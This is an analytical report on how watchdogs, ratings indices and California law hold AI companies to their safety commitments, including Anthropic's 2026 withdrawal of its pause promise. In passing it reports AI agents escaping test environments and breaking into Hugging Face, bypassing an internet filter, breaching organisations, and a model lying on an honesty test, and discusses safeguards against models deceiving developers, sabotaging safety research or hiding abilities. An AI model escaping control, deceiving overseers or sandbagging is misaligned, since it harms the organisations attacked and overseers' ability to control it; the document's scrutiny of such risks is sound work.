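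Two of the ten indicators for information sharing raise a more specific problem. One gives companies credit for answering FLI's survey, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. FLI appears to have organised that statement, in which case companies can improve their grades by joining FLI's own campaign. Whoever organised it, the indicator measures agreement with a policy more than openness with information.

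The effect on the total is small but can change the grade of a company near a boundary. If reviewers gave the ten indicators equal weight, each would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, so the four-point rise from an F to an A on one of them would add about 0.07 points. xAI, which had answered earlier surveys but not the 2026 one, fell 0.05 points short of a D-. With equal weights, it might have avoided a failing grade just by completing the survey, though reviewers may have ignored the indicator.

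Crediting survey answers is the easier of the two to defend. Companies control most of the evidence, and the survey lets them fill gaps with little effort. Z.ai, for example, said in the survey that it logs all internal use of its models and keeps the records for at least 30 days. But these answers already help a company in the domains they cover, so a separate indicator for taking part rewards the company twice.

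Several features of the index limit FLI's influence. Unlike SaferAI, FLI leaves the grading to people it doesn't employ. It also names these reviewers and publishes the grading sheets and survey answers, so companies can point out errors or omissions.

The separation is incomplete, because FLI picks the reviewers, selects the indicators and writes the sheets. In the existential safety sheet, FLI writes that Anthropic has "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race". That may be true, but it is a judgement in a document meant to supply evidence. FLI could remove such remarks from the sheets and report the two disputed indicators without grading them, and the index would lose little.

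### Confidential grades

FLI publishes reviewers' comments anonymously and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. This protects reviewers from pressure and probably makes their grades more candid. An academic may depend on AI companies for access to models or for students' jobs, and a researcher in Beijing might find it awkward to fail a Chinese company in public.

The average grade also hides how far the reviewers agreed. If five people graded a domain, five Cs would produce an average of 2.0, but so would two As, a C and two Fs, where the reviewers disagreed sharply. The published comments show at least one split. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

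Readers also cannot check whether the campaigners on the panel graded more harshly than the academics, which would be the most direct test of bias. FLI could publish the number of reviewers in each domain and their highest and lowest grades. With so few reviewers, an insider might guess who gave an extreme grade, but a range would reveal much less than a list of names.

### The companies' replies

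Companies have responded to FLI mostly through its survey. Five of the eight companies in the Winter 2025 edition took part in the survey, according to FLI's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). In 2026, five of nine took part, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Tegmark told AFP that FLI had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

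When AFP asked Mistral about its last place, the company said that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to the agency's report on NDTV. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. AFP noted that the three Chinese developers also release open models and also finished in the bottom half. (Its report swaps the places of DeepSeek and Z.ai.)

Mistral has a point about some indicators, such as whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company can control such training if it keeps the model's weights private, but largely can't once it publishes them. FLI does give open models some credit elsewhere, noting in its sheet on support for outside research that they give researchers deep access, which Anthropic and OpenAI reserve for a few partners.

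Most of Mistral's low grades have causes other than its release of open models. It has published no safety framework, and neither have Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. FLI found no account of Mistral testing its flagship model for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities. A company that releases open models can still write a framework and run such tests. Mistral arguably needs them more than its closed competitors do, because it can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

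## Trackers that hold companies to their own words

Mistral could dismiss its last place in FLI's index by saying that the index did not suit its approach. Companies would find it harder to dismiss a tracker that way, because a tracker measures them against their own promises. If a company has said it will test every new model before release, a critic needs only that promise and evidence that the company released a model untested. Nobody has to agree first on how much testing is enough or how dangerous AI is.

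In return, a tracker can't ask for more than the company promised, and companies turn out to dispute what their own words meant.

### AI Lab Watch and The Midas Project

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024 without funding or an organisation behind him (Stein-Perlman, 2024, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*). He listed actions that AI companies could take to improve safety and scored the companies on them. Because he used his own list rather than the companies' commitments, the site was closer to a rating than a tracker. But it also collected public information on what companies were doing, which people need to check whether a company has kept its promises.

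In 2025 Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard and started a second site on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, according to AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*. The new scores were very low. On one item, about whether companies were preparing to protect their weights and code from the top-priority operations of the most capable states (the attackers RAND's SL5 is meant to withstand), the best of seven companies scored 5 percent and five scored zero. Stein-Perlman said he didn't "feel great about the numbers". When a reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked why the site had so many of them, the reply was that they were much better than nothing. In September Stein-Perlman announced that he was no longer maintaining the site.

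The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, works more directly from companies' promises. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker appeared in February 2025, when the companies' safety frameworks were due. The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met their commitments. METR already listed Meta as having published a framework, so The Midas Project was asking for more than publication.

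That required judgement, because the Seoul text lets companies choose their own thresholds. Johnston announced the tracker in the discussion *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*, telling readers not to take the grades too seriously and calling them "one opinionated take" on the quality of the commitments.

A second tracker, Watchtower, records when companies violate or change their safety policies. Changes matter because a company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. Gallagher describes Watchtower's main findings on behalf of The Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

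### Scoring the White House pledges

Academics made the most systematic attempt to check companies' promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, presented at the AI ethics conference AIES 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the fifteen companies that signed the 2023 pledges and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

They divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the pledges' own wording. A company earned a point if its public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the wording described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

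OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent. The average was about 53 percent, although the paper and the journal's abstract page give slightly different figures between 52 and 54. The weakest pledge was the one on protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The results section says 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

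The indicators with very high or very low scores show what kinds of promise companies could easily document.

| Indicator | Companies with the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
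| Have a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies have a commercial reason to advertise what their models can do, so the first row is weak evidence of the pledge's effect. All sixteen earned the second point by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

A company that misses a point may still have kept its promise. Only the pledge on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so the pledge on weights barely applied to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

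Some of the high scores are also misleading. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2 percent, but half of them made no models that produce either and got full marks anyway. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did other things that worked against the pledge. For example, Meta's partnerships with child safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

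The criteria came word for word from the pledges, but the two researchers still had to interpret them. They initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, nearly a quarter, partly because the pledges were so vague.

The study also cannot show that the pledges changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged about 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the first group's business practices fitted the pledges better. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months.

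### xAI's limit on lying

A numerical promise should be easier to check. According to Gallagher, xAI's final framework, published in August 2025, barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models knowingly make false statements under pressure. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a reported rate of 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

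If the reported score is right, a tracker can conclude that xAI released a model almost 22 points over the limit. The release was still allowed if the framework, as worded that day, limited only general-purpose assistants, but if the limit covered every model, xAI broke its promise and made up an exception when it needed one. Gallagher paraphrases the rule rather than quoting it, and writes for the organisation making the accusation, so settling the matter requires the text of xAI's framework.

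Gallagher also argues that the risk of losing control may be greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. This is a good reason to apply the limit to them, but it concerns what xAI should have promised, so a tracker that relies on it is setting its own standard.

The limit was also very generous. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher places just under the threshold at 49 percent. The article calls this figure an "honesty rate" but presumably means the rate of lying. A tracker would have to record that xAI kept its promise, even though the model lied in almost half the test.

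Watchtower's case against Google rests on weaker evidence. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. A spokesperson first told The Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had already been using this new model. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed without Google's records. If the additional evaluations were thorough, Google may have kept its promise to test, though it told the public very little.

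### What California's law adds

Until recently, a company caught breaking its framework mainly risked embarrassment. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large developers to publish and follow a framework, and the EU Code of Practice puts similar duties on its signatories. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

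A tracker's finding can therefore lead to a legal case. The state may also need such findings, because the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but a company that skips a promised test may have no incident to report.

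Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment. They describe a law that lets companies design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. They still think California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The two accounts are compatible if the state has legal powers but lacks a routine for using them.

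Singer and colleagues list choices California faces, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The level of detail matters most to trackers, since each specific commitment gives them something to check. California's answer may also spread to New York and Illinois, which have similar laws. The report's contributors have close ties to those it concerns: one writer has since moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the state office that handles incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

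### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the law came within weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. On 10 February, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported The Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had violated the framework and so possibly the law. At the High level, the framework requires safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

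OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model.

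The timing counts against OpenAI, because it published the clarification with the model that the stricter reading would have affected, although it could have amended the framework beforehand. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, so its reading made the safeguards depend on something it could not measure well. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped international comparisons of how well models complete tasks independently.

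Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous. Encode's president was one of FLI's reviewers, so the critics come from a fairly small circle. But their complaint is more than a hostile reading, because according to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged in its own safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty on the complaint appears to have become public since, so the allegation remains unproven.

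The argument resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Johnston told Fortune that, on a plain reading, the models had reached the framework's Critical level, where OpenAI has promised to halt development (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). He also said the models clearly had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had found missing in February.

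Yet Johnston acknowledged that the flaws in this attack may not have been severe enough for one route to the Critical level, which requires a model to find unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". A model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Outsiders therefore had to argue about definitions even after a real attack. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models had reached the Critical level, but promised a technical report.

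### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure, closely monitored testing and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The suit concerns the testing behind the July attack, so it won't necessarily settle the separate complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

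California's lawsuit against OpenAI claims unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53. California's unfair competition law covers misleading statements by any business, so a company's safety assurances can create legal risk even when they appear outside the framework that SB 53 requires. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far below the maximum under SB 53, though a court could find many violations.

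An Attorney General can also demand evidence that trackers don't have access to. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these cases itself, and they may not all have been attacks. But the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI said the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified.

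### A report card on OpenAI's agreement

California also has promises to enforce from OpenAI's restructuring. Its Attorney General and Delaware's allowed the restructuring in October 2025, after negotiating conditions for nearly a year. According to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025), the nonprofit would control the new for-profit company and oversee its Safety and Security Committee, and the two offices would monitor OpenAI every quarter. The states helped write these promises, which include the regular checks that SB 53 lacks.

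A year later, critics who had already written to California's Attorney General about OpenAI's board published the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). The *Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The agreement gave the nonprofit a year to add one director who did not also sit on the company's board. About six weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, whose work had shaped METR's early proposals. With him, two of the nonprofit's eleven directors did not sit on the company's board.

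On a strict reading, OpenAI kept this promise. The report card objects that two directors cannot make the board independent of investors, which is a reasonable criticism of the agreement but doesn't show that OpenAI breached it. The verdict on safety is further from the agreement's text. It criticises OpenAI for removing safety from its mission statement and dissolving safety teams, but the duty it cites from the agreement is to give the Safety and Security Committee enough staff and resources. The report card says only that OpenAI's record suggests it might have fallen short of that duty.

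Such criticism may be justified, but it loses the tracker's main advantage, because OpenAI can dispute what the Attorneys General intended or how many staff a committee needs more easily than the number of independent directors it agreed to appoint.

### The risk of making specific promises

Trackers that hold companies to their own words can give them good reason to make vaguer promises. Suppose one company promises that its safeguards will stop 98 percent of misuse attempts, and they stop 96 percent. Another promises "appropriate" safeguards, and they stop 60 percent. A tracker would record a breach by the first company and probably none by the second. If the promises are legally binding, the first company may also face a fine.

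Anthropic's response to SB 53 fits this pattern. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher calls the compliance framework much thinner and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding mitigations to them. Gallagher is a critic, and a company might reasonably want to keep experimental commitments out of a document that a court could enforce. Still, SB 53's framework requirement doesn't cover the promises that outsiders would most like to enforce.

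Johnston has called the law's floor low, because a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The maximum fine, $1 million, is also small. Gallagher compares it with OpenAI's valuation at the time, $730 billion, which is 730,000 times as large. If OpenAI were found to have broken the law, the damage to its reputation might matter more than the fine.

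Better auditing would not solve this by itself. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its legal framework because the framework is easy to follow. Gallagher prefers the model used in financial accounting, where a nonprofit with technical expertise writes the rules under a federal regulator, instead of the companies being audited. Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, has argued instead that SB 53 is right not to prescribe standards while the technology is changing so fast. His argument is stronger for technical methods that may soon be out of date than for basic requirements, such as saying which models a limit covers before releasing one that exceeds it.

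## The weakening of pause commitments in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the best-known promise in the field, which was to pause if it couldn't make a dangerous model safe enough. By July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. These changes test how much outside standards can achieve, because a tracker has little to record if a company rewrites a promise before breaking it.

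### Anthropic's promise before and after

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The policy always allowed an exception based on what other developers did, and later versions widened it. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

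Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no general promise to pause. It has three narrower commitments, and each depends on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
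| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own risk reduction matches theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In version 3.0, "highly capable" describes only models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. None of the three commitments requires a delay for less capable models.

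Even for highly capable models, the promises to delay leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic has two close competitors, one with strong safeguards and one with almost none. Anthropic has no clear lead, and its competitors aren't all safe, so neither of the first two rows applies. Yet Anthropic says a race against careless developers is the situation it wants to prepare for. Uncertainty about competitors also keeps the promises from applying, because both require clear or strong evidence about other companies' models.

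GovAI describes this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The company did not remove any existing safeguards. It still promises to maintain its current protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), whatever its competitors do.

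### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

As recently as December 2025, METR found that all four companies' frameworks included conditions for halting both deployment and development. Anthropic's later changes are more clear-cut than those at the other three.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework commits the company to halting development at the Critical level until safeguards are adequate, but also lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework lets the company accept a risk when its security is weaker than recommended, possibly on the grounds that other companies protect similar models no better. Meta's current framework is more detailed than its predecessor and includes provisions on loss of control, which FLI welcomed, though it still counted Meta among the companies in retreat.

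According to GovAI, the reasoning behind such competitor clauses is that if a dangerous model with weak safeguards is already available, a second one adds little risk. This may be true of any single release. But if every company is allowed to match the least careful one, a single bad release can lower the standard for all of them, and each can truthfully say that it added little risk.

FLI reports its finding on all four companies in one sentence, gives no dates, and says that only "some" of them cited competitors. In its main recommendations, FLI asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their pause commitments, but for OpenAI and Meta it focuses on other matters, such as measurable thresholds. The evidence of a retreat is therefore strongest for Anthropic, which plainly changed its wording and explained why, and weakest for Meta.

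### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one pauses while the others continue, it says, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

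This argument depends on how much safer Anthropic makes its competitors by staying at the frontier. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's models add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its competitors' models add five. If a pause by Anthropic didn't affect its competitors, it would cut the total from six points to five. But if Anthropic's research and example keep its competitors safer, a pause could raise their share. If their share rose to seven points, the pause would make the world more dangerous. If it rose by only half a point, the total would still be lower than before the pause.

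A pause might also do good by alarming others into acting. Anthropic once hoped for this but no longer counts on it, for reasons given in Anthropic (2026). The company's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and more convincing laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available before the results. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects this "grey zone" to last a long time. He thinks a company that paused within it would mostly seem to be crying wolf.

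Karnofsky also argues that the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a very costly pause, so staff felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. The next set of safeguards would probably have had to withstand state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models could plausibly reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have those safeguards ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it just as much.

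Karnofsky's most persuasive evidence is about which of Anthropic's goals worked. The ASL-3 goal of blocking dangerous biological and chemical requests was difficult but achievable, and many teams worked together to meet it. The goals for higher levels seemed so far out of reach that staff could choose only between long shots and ordinary gradual improvements. Karnofsky concludes that a published goal drives work best when it is ambitious but achievable.

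### What the critics answer

The argument from competition depends on an estimate that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Anthropic is badly placed to make that estimate, because it gives the company a safety reason to do what also earns it the most money. The estimate may still be right, but somebody without the same interest should check it.

GovAI accepts that the collective problem is real and came to view the new policy more favourably than it had at first. It worries most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, a pause would have been a credible signal of danger. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the overall danger from its models. GovAI doubts that a report describing the risk as unacceptable but still justifying deployment would cause as much alarm as a pause. It also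 thinks Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation, since by the company's own reasoning only collective action can solve the problem.

The change in policy also reduced trust in Anthropic. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance. Another said people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky agrees that the policy easily gave the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic is responsible for this. But he points to the exceptions in the old policy and says he has seen few specifics about who promised what. Careful readers could have found the exceptions, which were public, but they had less reason to look for them in a footnote if Anthropic's staff described the policy as binding.

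Gallagher, a critic of Anthropic, thinks the company's old policy failed because its requirements applied only to Anthropic, which is close to the company's own explanation. Anthropic concluded that it should stop promising to meet some of those requirements alone, but Gallagher wants independent bodies to set minimum standards for every company.

By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. As FLI points out, each attached heavy conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and none of the proposals defined what would start or end a pause.

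### Anthropic's own comparison point

Version 3.0 lists what Anthropic plans to do alone beside what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
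| Helping expert-backed teams make far more damaging weapons | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the worst threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| Sabotage by widely trusted AI systems | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
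| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development and outside review of Risk Reports | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, insiders up to the chief executive and the models themselves |

In 2024, Karnofsky wanted outside institutions to publish more ambitious comparison points like the right-hand column, which a company now writes for itself. This is useful because Anthropic has stated what it believes safety requires, so it can't easily dismiss a similar demand from critics as ignorant. Its Risk Reports must also discuss whether it thinks it is meeting these recommendations, so readers should be able to track the gap between the two columns.

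But Anthropic can revise the right-hand column at any time, and expects to change it significantly. The column also depends on "strong" arguments, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

An independent standard can make that decision without waiting for the company. It can also include dangers that Anthropic leaves out. Version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation, and a reader with only Anthropic's table would not know they were missing. The table also doesn't show whether the middle column is as ambitious as it could be. Anthropic could adopt either of two GovAI suggestions without competitors having to do anything: promising minimum staffing for its safety goals, or requiring board approval before deploying models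 above a certain capability.

### How outsiders see a threshold move

FLI's reviewers called the companies' retreat a "moving goalpost", although Anthropic's letter grade for its framework rose in the same edition. SaferAI's scores are for the version of the framework before the rewrite. Stelling and colleagues had already found that companies were weakening some commitments without clear justification, and warned that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat unless companies log their changes and give reasons for them.

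Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy and a change log, and it explained the February rewrite, version 3.0, at length. But its update page, Anthropic (2026), links to marked-up comparisons for several small revisions and not for version 3.0. The change log describes that version only as a comprehensive rewrite and points elsewhere for a summary. GovAI's before-and-after comparison supplied much of the missing detail.

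Anthropic's change to its threshold for automated AI research shows why a fixed standard is useful. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crossed the first such threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one, which requires a model to compress two years of progress into one.

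Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the rules to suit one model. Anthropic had also published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risks without being required to. But someone who looked only at the current policy would see a model far below the threshold. A rater who still used the ability to replace an entry-level researcher as a threshold would see that the model was as close to it as before, and that Anthropic no longer had to do anything when the model reached it.

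An outside standard has to be specific to reveal a change in a commitment. Karnofsky's 2024 tripwire of automating or "dramatically accelerating" AI research is loose enough to fit both the old and the new versions, so comparing them against it would have shown no change.

Some revisions are also hard to classify as stricter or weaker. In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model had to "significantly help" a team cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Now it must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist, but the damage need only be comparable to that of Covid-19. The first change makes the threshold harder to reach and the second makes it easier. Outsiders can use a fixed standard to see that both parts changed, but they need Anthropic's reasons to judge whether the new threshold is better.

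### Amendments after the criticism

The clearest response to readers came on 2 April, in version 3.1. Anthropic wrote that readers had noted unclear language, and it added a statement that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. This is good evidence that criticism changed the text, because Anthropic gives readers as the reason. But the company also said that the amendment didn't significantly change the policy's substance. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the three competitor commitments, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

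Version 3.2, later in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. GovAI had complained that the policy required such reviews only under narrow conditions and that Anthropic was evaluating itself. The amendment partly addresses that complaint, though Anthropic did not credit GovAI or anyone else. Version 3.4 reduced openness inside the company by requiring Anthropic to show the full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

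None of the four revisions up to July restored the old promise, and version 3.4 kept the three competitor commitments. Version 3.4 took effect in the same month that FLI published its call for Anthropic to reverse the change, so it is weak evidence of whether the call had any influence. Max Tegmark of FLI told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. His evidence was that more companies had answered the survey, and he has an interest in saying it has an impact.

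### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work that summer, mostly because something had gone wrong.

The case closest to an if-then commitment came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The framework's threshold thus led to tighter controls and a partial pause, but it did not delay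 the model's release for long.

The other pauses followed incidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. By its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

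In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the pause to an agent that had got around an internet filter on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both accounts attribute the pause to an incident, and neither company named outside criticism as the reason for any of these pauses, though public attention to the Hugging Face attack may have made it harder to continue as before.

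In February Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow down by a significant amount because of a policy like Anthropic's. His prediction largely held over the summer, when the only pause tied to a framework was partial and brief. But the companies also stopped important work for weeks without waiting for competitors to do the same. This weakens the case against promising short pauses, for example until a company has found out how its models escaped from a test. It doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, which concerns pauses long enough for it to lose its place at the frontier, possibly lasting years.

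## Whether the AI ratings agree and whether companies act on them

By mid-2025 several groups were rating the same companies, and companies can more easily ignore outside critics who contradict one another. SaferAI and FLI both published their ratings on 17 July 2025, which makes their results easy to compare.

### The ratings of July 2025

Five companies appear in both ratings. SaferAI rated only their safety frameworks, while FLI's panel also considered what the companies had done. The table shows SaferAI's scores, as reported by TIME, and a third rating from the same week by AI Lab Watch (2025).

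| Company | SaferAI | FLI, out of 4.3 | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% (1st) | 2.64 (1st) | 27% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 2.10 (2nd) | 17% (3rd) |
| Meta | 22% (3rd) | 1.06 (5th) | 5% (4th) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 1.76 (3rd) | 21% (2nd) |
| xAI | 18% (5th) | 1.23 (4th) | 3% (5th) |

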